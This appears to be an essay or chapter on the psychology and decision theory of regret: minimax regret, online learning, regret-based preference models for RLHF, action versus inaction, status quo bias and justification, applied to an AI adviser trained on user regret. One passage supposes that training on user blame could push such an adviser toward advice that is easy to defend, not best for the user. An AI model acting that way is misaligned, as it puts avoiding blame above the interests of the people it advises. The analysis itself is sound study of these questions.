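A planner, unlike the accountant, can split a population between the two options. In the table of 50s, 40 and 90, suppose she gives the innovation to 80% of people. Her regret is 80% × 10 = 8 if it fails and 20% × 40 = 8 if it works, both less than the 10 she risks by giving it to everyone. When w is 4, so that the two pure choices have the same maximum regret, the best split is half and half.

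She splits here because she has no evidence about which state she is in. In *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2024) penalize the square of regret and find a reason to split even when a good trial has measured the effect. Suppose a trial finds 100 successes and 99 failures, where a success is worth 1, a failure is worth −1 and the status quo is worth 0. Under ordinary minimax regret, everyone gets the treatment, but nobody would if a single success had been a failure. Under squared regret, 54% get it, and the same change lowers this to 46%. The share rises quickly with the strength of the evidence, reaching about 98% when the result would just pass a 5% test.

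Kitagawa and colleagues also simulated a planner who sees one noisy measurement of a treatment whose true benefit is 1.

| | Ordinary regret | Squared regret |
|---|---|---|
| Average regret | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Standard deviation of regret | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Average squared regret | 0.16 | 0.11 |

With the ordinary rule, she has a 16% chance of treating nobody and losing the whole benefit. With the squared-regret rule, she has only a 1.4% chance of losing more than 95% of it, but she loses more on average. The squared-regret rule makes her hedge, as Markowitz did with his pension, but it doesn't favor the status quo, because the formula treats the two options alike.

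Opocher doubts that such rules have much practical use, because it is hard to imagine a policymaker assigning a whole population to a treatment at random. An AI adviser with many users could do it more easily. It could suggest the start-up to 54 of every 100 accountants in the same position, though they might object if they learned that others had received different advice.

### Regret in online learning

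An online learning algorithm makes the same kind of decision repeatedly and learns from the results, whereas a planner with trial data decides once. The algorithm's regret is the total reward that the best fixed policy in hindsight would have earned, minus the total that the algorithm earned.

Suppose the algorithm chooses in every round between the status quo, worth 50, and the innovation, whose results vary around an average of either 40 or 90. If it always keeps the status quo and the innovation averages 90, its regret grows by 40 a round and reaches 40,000 after 1,000 rounds. Trying the innovation in the first 20 rounds instead adds about 200 to its regret if the average is 40, and those trials are enough to identify the better option unless the results are very noisy. An algorithm that is always cautious therefore cannot keep its regret low in both cases.

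Computer scientists call an algorithm "no-regret" if its average regret per round shrinks toward zero over time. In many problems, the lowest achievable total regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so 100 times as many rounds produce only 10 times as much regret. Comparing the algorithm with a single fixed policy is too lenient when the best option changes. A stricter measure, tracking regret, compares it with a sequence of policies that switches a set number of times.

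*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of feedback. With full information, the algorithm learns after each round what every option would have earned. With bandit feedback, it learns only what its own choice earned. Formal regret includes the value the algorithm missed even if nobody observes that value, and researchers can prove limits on regret in advance.

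Thompson sampling, a popular way to explore, picks each option with the probability that the option is best, given the evidence so far. Kitagawa and colleagues found that their minimax rule for squared regret takes the same form, although their planner decides only once and so gains nothing from exploring.

### Preference models and assistance games

Developers often train AI systems by showing people two examples of behavior and asking which they prefer. Learning from the answers requires a model of how people choose. The usual model assumes that people favor the example with more total reward. In 2022, W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed a model based on regret, in which people favor the example whose decisions come closer to the best possible ones.

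The usual preference model and the regret model can disagree. For example, a car might lose 1 point per move, gain 1 for collecting a coin and gain 50 for reaching a goal five moves away. In one clip, it makes two moves toward the goal and scores −2. In another, it makes two moves away from the goal, picks up a coin and scores −1. The usual model compares these scores, so it predicts that people will prefer the detour. But the car could have finished with 45 points from its start, and after the detour it can finish with 42 at most. The detour therefore has a regret of 3 and the direct route has none, so the regret model predicts the opposite. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports that Knox and colleagues found the regret model a better fit to people's preferences. The choice of model has mattered less for chatbots, because developers mostly train them on single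 responses, where the two models largely agree.

Regret in this model leaves out luck, because it compares what the options were worth on average when the decision was made. If the start-up fails, the accountant who left to join it has a regret of 40 measured by the outcome, but no regret in this model, since leaving was the better choice on average.

In assistance games, regret measures how well a person and an AI assistant perform together. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what she currently wants, and the assistant responds to what it saw her do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues define assistance regret as the gap between the reward the pair received and the reward that the best pair of policies, one for each of them, would have produced in hindsight. A pair can have high regret even when the assistant responds as well as possible to vague requests, if the two could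 have settled on clearer signals.

Their algorithms run efficiently and, over many rounds, earn at least about 63% of what the best pair would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. In their model, the assistant observes the shared reward after every round. The developer of a real adviser does not observe how much a user gained or lost, so it is tempting to ask users about their regret.

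## Why people regret acting more than not acting, and when the order reverses

An investor who misses out on $1,200 has the same formal regret whether she switched her shares or kept them, but most people expect switching to feel worse. In 1982, Kahneman and Tversky described two investors who both own shares in company A and would have been $1,200 better off with shares in company B. Paul already owned A and decided against switching to B, while George owned B and switched to A. Feldman (2019), in *What is normal?*, reports that 92% of 138 participants thought George would feel more regret.

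People regret a bad outcome more when it followed from acting than from not acting. This action effect is the main reason to expect a regret-trained adviser to recommend leaving things alone. But the effect is probably smaller than the 92% figure suggests, and it tends to reverse when the decision follows an earlier bad outcome. It also fades with time, and some studies find it reversed when people look back on their whole lives.

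### How large the action effect is

Kahneman and Tversky thought it was easier for George to imagine not acting than for Paul to imagine acting. In 1986, Kahneman and Dale Miller developed this idea into norm theory, which holds that when something abnormal leads to a bad outcome, the normal alternative comes to mind at once and intensifies the regret. For George, the normal alternative was keeping his shares.

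Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020) point out in *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making* that Kahneman and Miller didn't explain why inaction should be more normal than action. A second explanation for why people regret acting more is that they hold someone who acts more responsible for what follows than someone who doesn't. Under both explanations, a person should regret doing nothing more than acting if everyone expects her to act, because inaction is then abnormal and invites blame.

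Feldman tested how norms affect regret in four experiments with about 1,200 people in total, and preregistered the last one. People attributed more regret to action when the story made inaction normal. The effect shrank when the story made action normal, and it reversed when two or more features of the story made action normal.

The 92% is a share of people, so it doesn't show how much more regret they thought George would feel. They also had to pick one of the two men. Esade's *Do we really feel stronger emotions when we act?* describes seven experiments in which Ioannis Evangelidis and Manissa Gunadi varied the question. People given only two answers tended to pick the character who had acted. When people could also answer that both characters felt the same, most typically did. Most people also gave the two characters similar ratings when they rated each one separately. Asking users to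 rate their own regret is closer to these separate ratings, so a developer who does this should expect a smaller difference between acting and not acting than Kahneman and Tversky's question produces.

All these participants were guessing how fictional people would feel. In *A regret-induced status quo bias*, Antoinette Nicolle and colleagues (2011) studied people's regret over their own mistakes. Participants made difficult visual judgments in a brain scanner, with one answer set as the default each time, and reported more regret after wrongly rejecting the default than after wrongly accepting it. The brain activity that followed wrong rejections also predicted that they would accept the default on the next trial. So the asymmetry also exists in regret people actually feel, at least when the stakes are low and they report it within seconds.

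Other recent evidence is mixed. *Do we regret group actions more than group inactions?* (2025) reports three experiments in which researchers described the US Congress's stalemate over aid to Ukraine as either an active or a passive decision. The individual results were inconsistent, but combined they showed a small action effect. *Investigating the conditional effects of action versus inaction decisions on regret* (2026) covers nine studies of people who had a good reason for deciding either to switch course or not to. The two groups felt equally responsible, and their decisions affected regret equally.

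That last result may matter most for an AI adviser. People sometimes see doing nothing as not having decided, which protects them from blame. The accountant loses this protection once she has described the start-up to an adviser, read its answer and chosen to stay. If staying turns out badly, she will remember making the decision. The action effect may therefore be weaker among people who ask for advice than among people who don't actively decide, although no study cited here compares the two groups.

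### Why people keep what they have

If people expect to regret acting more than not acting, they have a reason to leave things as they are. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1988 that people favor the status quo. In one of their scenarios, participants imagined inheriting money from a great-uncle and chose among shares in a moderately risky company, shares in a riskier one, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Some inherited cash. Others inherited a portfolio already invested largely in one of the four, and learned that the taxes and fees for changing it would be insignificant. An investment attracted more people when the great-uncle had already chosen it. Xiao, Lam and colleagues later repeated four of the scenarios and found this status quo bias in three.

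The bias doesn't show that regret is the cause. Anderson (2003), in *The psychology of doing nothing*, reviewed research on four ways people avoid decisions: putting them off, keeping the status quo, preferring omissions, and refusing an offer after missing a better one. His model has three main components: people weigh costs and benefits, anticipate regret, and may find it hard to select any option.

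An employee might keep the same health plan for ten years for any of three reasons. Comparing plans might take her a weekend and save her only $50, so keeping the old one is sensible. She might fear that she will switch just before needing a treatment that only the old plan covers. Or she might not know how to rank the 12 plans on offer. Only the fear of switching involves regret. An adviser could remove much of the other two reasons by comparing the plans for her, so how often people keep old plans today is a poor guide to how often they would regret switching with help.

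It is also unclear whether people mind the act or the change. The two usually go together, but a default can separate them. For example, a woman who isn't an organ donor might receive a form that enrolls her unless she ticks a box. Her status changes if she does nothing, and she has to act to keep it. Han, Quadflieg and Ludwig (2023) note in *Decision avoidance and post-decision regret* that about 90% of people are listed as donors in European countries that enroll everyone who doesn't opt out, compared with about 15% in countries where people must opt in.

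In 1992, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron separated act from change by adding an investment manager to the story of the two investors. The manager will switch a client's shares unless the client objects. One client objects and keeps his old shares, another says nothing and gets the new ones, and both lose money. Feldman and colleagues report that participants attributed more regret to the client who objected, even though he kept his old shares. This suggests that people regret the act rather than the change, and an adviser that learned from them would tell clients not to object.

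Han and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion when they pooled 59 comparisons from 13 papers. They measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's ratings vary. Regret was 0.45 standard deviations lower among people who kept the status quo than among people who changed it. If the ratings follow a bell curve, there is about a 62% chance that a randomly chosen person who changed the status quo would report more regret than a randomly chosen person who kept it. Omission itself was associated with 0.11 standard deviations more regret, but this difference was not statistically significant.

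Neither result is conclusive. Ritov and Baron ran the cleaner test, varying act and change within the same story, but they used only one story. Han and colleagues had far more data, but their studies of omission differed from their studies of the status quo in many other ways. They also found signs that researchers had published striking results more readily than weak ones, though these signs were less clear in the status quo studies. A reasonable estimate for the effect of keeping the status quo is 0.45 or somewhat less, and any effect of pure inaction remains doubtful.

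### Refusing the second-best offer

Missing one good offer can make people refuse the next, an effect psychologists call inaction inertia. In 1995, Orit Tykocinski and colleagues asked people how likely they were to buy a car with a $500 rebate. People told that they had just missed a $2,500 rebate were less willing to buy than people told that they had missed a $750 rebate.

There are two common explanations. One is that a missed rebate of $2,500 makes a $500 one look small. The other is that buying the car now would remind the buyer of what she could have had, while if she walks away, she can tell herself that she never wanted it. If the accountant turned down a 2% share in a start-up last year, she could turn down 1% in another now for the same reasons, even though last year's offer has no bearing on whether this one is good for her.

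The inaction inertia effect has held up moderately well. In *Inaction Inertia Effect*, Borborema, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) repeated four of the original scenarios with 436 Brazilians and matched the original results in 6 of 12 comparisons. In the car scenario, people who had missed a much better rebate were clearly less willing to buy, but in the fitness center scenario, people who had missed a much better offer were more willing to join than people who had missed nothing. A 2021 replication found the effect only when the missed offer was much better than the new one.

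Refusing the second offer may not spare people regret. Han and colleagues found three usable comparisons, and in all three, people who refused the second offer appeared to regret their decision more than people who took it. Three comparisons from two papers are too few to rely on. But if the pattern is real, people would report more regret with an adviser that told them to refuse because they expected to regret accepting than with one that told them to forget the missed offer.

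### Vaccination

The best-known evidence that people prefer harmful omissions to harmful acts is Ritov and Baron's 1990 vaccination study. Participants imagined a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could kill some children. Participants gave the highest risk of death from the vaccine that they would accept for their own child. Someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any risk below 10 in 10,000. Many participants set a much lower limit, about 5 in 10,000 on average. They would rather leave the child exposed to roughly twice the risk of death than risk causing the death by vaccinating.

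Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb (2003) disputed this finding in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, arguing that the response scales in earlier studies had made people look more reluctant to vaccinate than they were. When they asked students and other adults to choose between vaccinating and not vaccinating at equal risk, a clear majority of both groups chose to vaccinate. Few people mentioned action or inaction when they explained their choice. Their answers depended more on whether they expected to regret giving a child a fatal vaccine or leaving a child unprotected.

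Feldman and colleagues acknowledge the criticism but see wide support for omission preference outside vaccination. Much of this support comes from studies of moral judgment. In one classic scenario, a tennis player wants his opponent to fall ill before their match. People judge him more harshly if he recommends a dish that will make the opponent sick than if he says nothing when the opponent orders it. When Siu Kit Yeung, Tijen Yay and Feldman pooled the research on omissions, they found larger effects on judgments of morality and blame than on decisions. People who ask an AI adviser about their own lives are usually making decisions, so the smaller effects are the relevant ones.

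Connolly and Reb's explanation fits later findings about health more broadly. Noel Brewer, Jessica DeFrank and Melissa Gilkey (2016), in *Anticipated regret and health behavior*, combined 81 studies with 45,618 participants. These studies measured the regret people expected to feel if they did something, such as getting a vaccine, or if they didn't. People who expected to regret acting were less likely to act, and people who expected to regret not acting were more likely to. Across all the studies, anticipated regret correlated at 0.50 with what people intended to do and 0.29 with what they did.

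Anticipated regret over acting was less strongly linked to intentions when the hazard was mild or far off, but the link for anticipated regret over not acting did not weaken. Someone deciding whether to be screened for a cancer that might appear in 20 years could still be moved by the thought of regretting a skipped test. These are correlations, and people may say they would regret skipping a test because they already intend to take it. Still, the correlations are hard to reconcile with the idea that anticipated regret mainly keeps people from acting, since in health decisions it often gives them a reason to act.

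### After an earlier bad outcome

Paul and George had no particular reason to change their investments, but many real decisions come after something has gone wrong. Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002), in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, tested what difference this makes with a story about two soccer coaches. One coach fields three new players, the other keeps his team as it was, and both teams lose 3–0. Some participants read that both teams had lost their previous match 4–0, some that both had won it 4–0, and some read nothing about it.

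The first column of figures in the table combines three experiments with 390 students. The ratings come from one of these, in which 75 students rated each coach's regret from 1 to 7.

| Previous match | Share who thought the coach who made changes felt more regret | Regret of the coach who made changes | Regret of the coach who kept his team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won | 91% | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| No information | 78% | 4.9 | 4.0 |
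| Lost | 31% | 2.9 | 4.8 |

After a win, people thought a coach who changed his team would feel far more regret than one who didn't, in line with the saying "never change a winning team." After a defeat, they thought the coach who made no changes would feel more regret, since the other could tell himself that he had at least tried.

The students' ratings of responsibility followed the same pattern. After a win, they held the active coach more responsible for the new defeat, and after a loss, the passive coach. Once Zeelenberg and colleagues accounted for these ratings, the result of the previous match no longer predicted regret.

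A defeat has this effect only if it suggests that something needs fixing. In another experiment, amateur teams lost their first match either to other amateurs or to top professional teams, then lost their next match to amateurs. Of 50 students, 38 thought the passive coach would feel more regret when the first opponents had been amateurs, but only 27 of 50, close to an even split, thought so when they had been professionals. An amateur coach learns little from losing to professionals about whether his team needs new players.

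Across studies, Han and colleagues also found that after a bad earlier outcome, people who kept the status quo felt more regret than people who changed it, by 1.40 standard deviations. That is about three times the size of the usual effect and in the opposite direction, but it rests on only four comparisons. When Feldman gave the coaches' story to 231 students in Hong Kong, a previous defeat reduced the regret they attributed to action by only about half a standard deviation. When they also imagined living in a society that prized action, they attributed clearly more regret to inaction than to action.

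*Regret and the Status Quo*, a commentary on these experiments, extends the principle beyond sport to the US Food and Drug Administration. In this case, the tilt toward caution comes from what the public expects of the agency. Officials will regret approving a bad drug if the public expects them to protect people from such drugs, but they would regret delaying a good one if the public instead expected them to let people decide for themselves.

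People who ask an AI for advice are probably more like the losing coaches than like Paul and George. They often write because a job has become unbearable or a treatment has stopped working. Suppose the accountant's firm has just cut her pay for the second time. If she stays and it cuts her pay again, she is likely to blame herself for not leaving. An adviser trained on the regret of people in her position could learn to tell them to leave, even when a third cut is unlikely and the start-up is a poor choice.

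### Recent regrets and lifelong regrets

People who look back on their lives often regret something they failed to do, such as finishing a degree or spending more time with a parent. This seems to contradict the action effect. To reconcile the two, Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec proposed in *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret* (1994) that people regret actions more at first and inactions more in the long run.

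In one of their scenarios, two students are only moderately happy at their university. One transfers and the other stays, and both decisions turn out badly. Most participants (76%) said the student who transferred would feel more regret on learning of the mistake, but 63% said the one who stayed would feel more regret in the long run.

Gilovich and Medvec offered several explanations. People do more to repair a mistaken action, for example by transferring back, and they work harder to make peace with it if they can't repair it. The imagined benefits of a missed chance can grow, since nothing ever contradicts them. The fears that held a person back also fade, so years later she can no longer see why she didn't act.

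They then asked 32 people about their own regrets. Looking back on the past week, 53% regretted their worst action more than their worst inaction. Looking back on their whole lives, only 16% did. Richardson and Gilovich (2023), in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, repeated this study with 2,600 visitors to a museum in Chicago. Each visitor wrote down an action and an inaction they regretted, from either the last few days or their whole life, and chose the one they regretted more.

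| | Regretted the action more: recent past | Regretted the action more: whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Original study (32 people) | 53% | 16% |
| Museum study (2,600 people) | 58% | 51% |

The museum study confirms that regrets over action become less common relative to regrets over inaction with time, but the change is small, and lifelong regrets split almost evenly between the two. Richardson and Gilovich suspect that many visitors were young and had had less time for the shift to take place. In 2022, Yeung and Feldman repeated four of the 1994 studies. They found the pattern in three, with weaker effects than in the originals, but not in the study of people's own regrets. They suspected that this study used "action" to mean doing something, whereas most of the research uses it to mean making a change.

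Unlike the stories about the investors and coaches, these comparisons don't hold the size of the loss constant. People choose their own worst regrets, and not finishing a degree may have harmed someone more than anything she did. Lifelong regrets over inaction could therefore reflect larger losses, even if people regret action and inaction equally when the losses are equal. The story of the two students comes closer to a fair test, but it measures what people believe about others.

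The kind of regret people name most often may also be the less intense kind. In *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets?*, Towers, Williams and colleagues (2016) surveyed 500 New Zealanders about the greatest regret of their lives, which on average dated back almost 22 years. Of these regrets, 54% were over inactions. But the regrets over actions were slightly more intense, the opposite of what Gilovich and Medvec's theory predicts. *Investigating the content and correlates of undergraduate students' academic regrets* also found slightly more intense regret over actions in one group of students.

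Kahneman had raised a similar objection in 1995. He distinguished hot regret, the immediate painful reaction to a bad outcome, from wistful regret, a mild and almost pleasant sadness about what might have been. He thought lifelong regrets over inaction were mostly wistful and didn't trouble people much. Instead of trading further replies, Kahneman, Gilovich and Medvec ran studies together. *Varieties of regret* reports that regrets over actions mainly brought hot emotions such as anger, while regrets over inactions brought wistful feelings, as Kahneman had expected, but also despair. A survey with only the question "How much do you regret it?" could therefore give wistfulness and despair the same score.

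### Regret at the age of 80

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, popularized the long view of regret. In 1994 he had a well-paid job at a New York investment firm and wanted to sell books on the internet. His boss told him it was a good idea, but a better one for somebody who didn't already have a good job. In a 2001 interview with the Academy of Achievement, Bezos said he made the decision using a "regret minimization framework". He pictured himself at 80, wanting to have as few regrets as possible. He was sure that he wouldn't regret trying and failing, but that never having tried would haunt him. The annual bonus he would lose by leaving mid-year no longer seemed important.

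His choice was almost the same as the accountant's, but minimizing regret favored leaving because he imagined looking back from age 80. By then, he would have long forgotten the lost bonus and the awkwardness of failure, and would regret only the missed chance.

The framework depends on how accurately people can predict their own regret. Bezos never had to find out how he would feel about having failed. People who lost their savings when their companies collapsed might give a different account at 80, but interviewers seldom ask them how they made the decision. The framework can also favor a bold choice with poor long-term prospects, because it makes short-term losses look trivial.

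### What happens to premise 2

Premise 2 holds that, at equal loss, people report more regret after acting than after not acting, which is too strong as a general claim. It is most likely to be true when a person's situation was satisfactory before she decided, when acting meant changing it, and when the developer asks soon afterwards. Even then, the difference is probably modest. Regret over not acting can also depend on what people notice. *What You See Is What You Regret* found that highlighting the alternatives increases this regret.

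The coaches' ratings give a rough idea of how much a person's history could matter to an adviser. In the earlier choice between a status quo worth 50 and an innovation worth 90 or 40, minimizing average formal regret required a 20% chance that the innovation would work. If the adviser instead weighted regret after acting and regret after not acting in the same ratio as the students' ratings, it would require a 23% chance with no information about the user's history, 28% if things had been going well, and 13% if they had been going badly. The exact figures mean little, because a rating of 4 isn't necessarily twice as much regret as a rating of 2, but the direction of the effect is clear. The same training could make an adviser too cautious with contented users and too quick to recommend change to unhappy ones.

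The timing of the survey matters in a similar way. A developer who surveys users after a week will mostly record hot regret, which is more often about actions. A survey decades later would record more regret about missed chances, but no company can wait that long to train a product. Developers will therefore tend to survey early, which tilts the product toward inaction. Survey timing is a more dependable source of caution than the action effect itself, which depends on what happened to the user before she asked for advice.

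## Why conventional and easily defended choices are regretted less

For the accountant, staying in her secure job is the conventional option as well as the default, so an adviser trained to minimize regret may have a second reason to recommend it. If the job disappoints her, she can tell herself that anyone would have kept it, an excuse she won't have if she leaves and the start-up fails.

Psychologists have two explanations for why people regret conventional choices less. According to norm theory, a bad outcome hurts more after an unusual choice because people can easily imagine having made the usual one. According to decision justification theory, people blame themselves less for a usual choice because it is easier to defend. If regret depends on how unusual a choice is, an adviser can lower it only by steering people toward usual choices. But if regret depends on how well people can justify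 a choice, good reasons could protect someone who makes an unusual one. The evidence favors justification, although justification doesn't explain everything.

### Exceptions and routines

Kahneman and Miller (1986) illustrated norm theory with two car accidents. A driver who has an accident on an unfamiliar route can readily picture his usual drive home, while a driver who has the same accident on his usual route has no equally obvious comparison.

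In another of their examples, Mr. Jones almost never picks up hitchhikers and Mr. Smith often does. Each gives a man a ride, and the man robs him. Of 138 people, 88% expected Jones to feel more regret. Kutscher and Feldman (2018), in *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret*, put the same question to 342 Americans, and 92% chose Jones. They also repeated the story of the two drivers, and 81% thought the one on the unfamiliar route would be more upset, compared with 82% in the original study. Participants rated the two accidents as about equally random, so they don't seem to have thought the unfamiliar route was riskier.

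As with the two investors, these percentages exaggerate the effect, because people had to pick one man. *Impact of past behavior normality* (Fillon, Kutscher and Feldman, 2020) combined 48 studies of the exceptionality effect, the tendency to regret a bad outcome more when it follows an exception to one's routine. In studies where people compared two characters side by side, the effect was almost 2 standard deviations. In experiments where people judged one kind of behavior at a time, it was 0.60, or 0.66 for regret and similar feelings alone. Both figures are somewhat larger than the 0.45 for changing the status quo. However, only seven of the studies had more than 100 participants, and all 48 came from the US, the UK, Canada or France.

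These studies concern a person's own routine, which can differ from what most people do. Kutscher and Feldman's participants expected Jones, who usually drives past hitchhikers, to feel more regret than Smith, who usually picks them up. They expected this even though 95% thought Jones's habit was more common and 91% thought other people would criticize Smith more. An adviser that learned from their answers would tell both of them to keep to their habits.

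A routine may also stop protecting people from regret once they have decided to change it. Fillon and colleagues imagine an actress who always smokes before a performance. If she forgets her cigarette and the show flops, she may blame the change. But if she has resolved to quit for her voice and then smokes before a flop, she may regret the cigarette. The exceptionality effect reversed in three experiments where the routine was not the status quo, though all three came from a single article. This deserves more research because many people who ask for advice want to change something.

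### Justifying a choice

*Regret in Decision Making* (Connolly and Zeelenberg, 2002) divides regret into two parts, one from comparing the outcome with what another option would have brought, and the other from blaming oneself for having chosen badly. If the start-up fails, the accountant will probably miss her old salary even if she decided well, but she will blame herself only if she thinks she decided badly. Convention can reduce self-blame by providing an excuse, and so can other reasons, such as the recent defeat that justified a coach in changing his team.

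To reduce regret, the reason for a choice only has to satisfy the person who made it. Reb and Connolly (2007), in *The Effects of Action, Normality, and Decision Carefulness on Anticipated Regret*, give the example of a mother who decides against a vaccine because of a dream. She may feel entirely justified, yet give other people a different explanation because she knows the dream won't persuade them.

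Reb and Connolly tested whether justification explains how both action and convention affect regret. In their study, 76 American students read about two mothers who had either both vaccinated their children against flu or both chosen not to. One mother had made the same choice as most people she knew, and the other had gone against what most people she knew had done. Vaccinating and not vaccinating carried equal risks, and each child was very sick for almost three weeks. The students imagined being each mother and rated their regret from 0 to 10.

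Students expected less regret from vaccinating than from not vaccinating, with ratings of 6.8 and 8.2 for the first mother they read about. They also rated vaccinating as more justifiable, which accounted for part of the difference in regret. Convention mattered less. When students had read about only one mother, their regret ratings averaged 7.5 whether or not she had done what the people she knew did. The ratings differed only when students could compare the two mothers, averaging 7.1 for the conventional choice and 7.7 for the unconventional one. Students who saw a larger gap in how justifiable the two choices were also tended to expect a larger gap in regret.

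In three further experiments, Reb and Connolly varied how the mother decided. A careful mother consulted several doctors, medical journals, and her family and friends, while a careless mother consulted none of them.

| Participants | Regret after a careful decision | Regret after a careless decision |
|---|---|---|
| 180 students in the US | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| 190 students in Singapore | 7.0 | 8.1 |
| 166 students in the US, also told what most people she knew did | 6.5 | 7.5 |

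In the last of these experiments, following convention did not significantly reduce regret. Regret ratings were slightly higher for conventional mothers (7.3) than for unconventional ones (6.7). Making a careful decision therefore protected people from regret more reliably than making a conventional one. Regret after a careful decision was still above the middle of the scale, which fits the theory, since deciding carefully does not cure a sick child.

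All these students imagined their regret, and always over the same decision. In the first two experiments in the table, Reb and Connolly also measured justifiability by asking about self-blame, on a scale much like the one for regret, so the strong link they found between self-blame and regret may partly come from the similar questions. The effect of carefulness doesn't depend on the self-blame measure.

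Some regret over exceptions is hard to explain by self-blame. In another of Kutscher and Feldman's scenarios, a man walks in on a robbery at a store and loses the use of his arm. Participants rated his regret over visiting that store from 1 to 5. The average was 4.0 if it was his usual store, 4.3 if he went there only because his usual store was closed, and 4.7 if he went there for a change of pace. He can hardly blame himself for the closure, so norm theory seems to explain at least part of the effect. Choosing the exception may add self-blame, possibly because people attribute more free will to exceptional choices than to routine ones, as Fillon, Lantian and colleagues (2022) found.

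### Anticipating regret in a store

If people regret conventional choices less, those who think about regret beforehand should favor them. Simonson (1992) tested this in *The Influence of Anticipating Regret and Responsibility on Purchase Decisions*, with 218 students and a series of imaginary purchases. In some, they could buy a wedding present in July's sale or wait for August's, which might be better or worse. In others, they chose between a well-known brand and a cheaper, lesser-known one with the same features, such as a $299 Panasonic video recorder and a $209 SounDesign.

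| Students' situation before choosing | Bought in the current sale | Chose the better-known brand |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 54% | 50% |
| Expected to learn which choice was better | 56% | 58% |
| Also expected the researchers to rate their decisions | 51% | 55% |
| Expected to learn which choice was better, and compared how they would feel about each mistake | 63% | 67% |

Thinking about mistakes appears to have raised the share of students choosing the current sale by 9 percentage points and the share choosing the better-known brand by 17. But the students who thought about mistakes also expected to learn which choice was better, and compared with other students who expected this, the increases were only 7 and 9 points. Simonson also treated several choices by the same student as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Still, he found the sale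 effect again in a follow-up study, and in a study of 41 students who thought aloud while choosing, the increases were about 15 points for both the sale and the brand.

Buying in July, unlike waiting, was an action, and most students in a later study thought that most consumers would buy now. Thinking about regret therefore made people more likely to act when acting was the conventional choice.

Among students who compared the possible mistakes in choosing a brand, 57% expected to be more upset with themselves if the cheaper brand proved inferior, but 59% expected to feel greater regret if the expensive brand proved no better. Simonson compares this to betting on horses. Someone who backs a long shot and loses to the favorite feels responsible for taking an obvious risk, while someone who backs the favorite and sees the long shot win has missed a large payout. The students' choices were in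 line with the self-blame they expected, but their answers about regret didn't predict which brand they chose. An adviser could therefore draw opposite conclusions about brands from two surveys with slightly different wording.

Well-known brands are also safer, so these choices don't isolate the effect of convention. Simonson asked another 122 students to imagine looking for an article somewhere in a decade of journal issues. People usually start with the first issue, but this is no more likely to find the article quickly than starting with the last. If the article turned out to be at the opposite end from where they started, 69% expected more regret after starting with the last issue. But if it was in the issue where they started, 62% expected to be happier after starting with the last one. A developer who measured only regret would record the extra pain when an unconventional choice fails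 but miss the extra pleasure when it succeeds.

### Advisers who expect blame

People who choose for others have their own reasons to be conventional. Simonson also asked the 122 students to imagine that a friend had bought a CD player for them. If the friend had chosen badly, 82% would be more upset about a cheap player that proved unreliable than about an expensive one that proved no better. A friend who wants to avoid their anger should therefore buy the well-known brand, even though the cheaper one might spare them regret, judging by the 59% in the earlier experiment.

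Doctors who fear lawsuits face a similar incentive. A doctor may order a scan she considers unnecessary because a patient could sue her for missing a tumor but is unlikely to sue over a pointless scan. This practice, called defensive medicine, often means doing more rather than less. Florian Artinger, Sabrina Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer have surveyed managers about the same habit in organizations, where a manager may pass over the option she thinks best for one that is easier to defend if it fails.

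Training can give an AI system an incentive to avoid blame, even though nobody can sue it or end its career. If users give an adviser lower scores when they blame it for a bad outcome, training on those scores will favor advice that they find hard to fault. Asking users whether they regret their own decisions would be safer than asking whether the adviser let them down, but some users will probably answer the second question when asked the first.

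### When convention and good reasons conflict

Suppose the accountant spends two months checking the start-up's finances and talking to former employees before she leaves, while a colleague stays in the same secure job without much thought. Both decisions turn out equally badly. Reb and Connolly's results suggest that the accountant will have less to regret, because deciding carefully reduced regret by one or two points, while convention often had no detectable effect. An adviser could therefore lower her regret by helping her decide well, whichever option she picks. However, Reb and Connolly suspect that careful analysis offers less comfort after some kinds of decision, such as choosing the wrong spouse.

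The couple who put all their savings into a heavily mortgaged house have the opposite problem, since their choice is conventional but risky. If prices fall, they can tell themselves that everyone was buying, which may reduce their self-blame but not their loss. These experiments can't settle whether the excuse or the loss matters more, because they compare choices that turn out equally badly. If the excuse matters a great deal, an adviser trained to minimize regret could lead people into popular risks, such as buying homes during a housing boom.

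What counts as conventional also depends on the community. Singapore has vaccination rates above 96%, and students there expected more regret if the mother had not vaccinated (8.2) than if she had (6.9). American students who read the same accounts of careful and careless mothers expected about the same regret either way. Feldman found that past behavior, expectations about a situation and social norms each affect regret, by 0.51 to 0.85 standard deviations. An accountant whose parents and siblings all founded companies might regret staying more than leaving. An adviser trained on pooled reports that lack such details would give this accountant advice suited to people from different families.

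Groups are also hard to compare because they may use the scale differently. The students in Singapore gave higher regret ratings overall than the Americans (7.5 versus 6.6). A developer who saw only such averages might wrongly conclude that an adviser served users in Singapore less well.

### How a recommendation changes regret

An AI's recommendation can justify an unusual choice. The careful mothers were careful partly because they consulted doctors, and the accountant could be careful in the same way by consulting a capable AI system. If it advised her to leave and the start-up failed, she could tell herself that she had taken good advice. Her friends might find that reason weak, but it would only have to satisfy her. An adviser that users trust could therefore recommend unconventional options and cause less regret than those options usually do.

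Advice may have the opposite effect on someone who refuses it. If the adviser recommends staying, and the accountant leaves and fails, she may regret leaving more than if she had never asked, because she ignored a warning. Her reported regret would seem to confirm that the cautious advice was right, even though the advice caused some of that regret.

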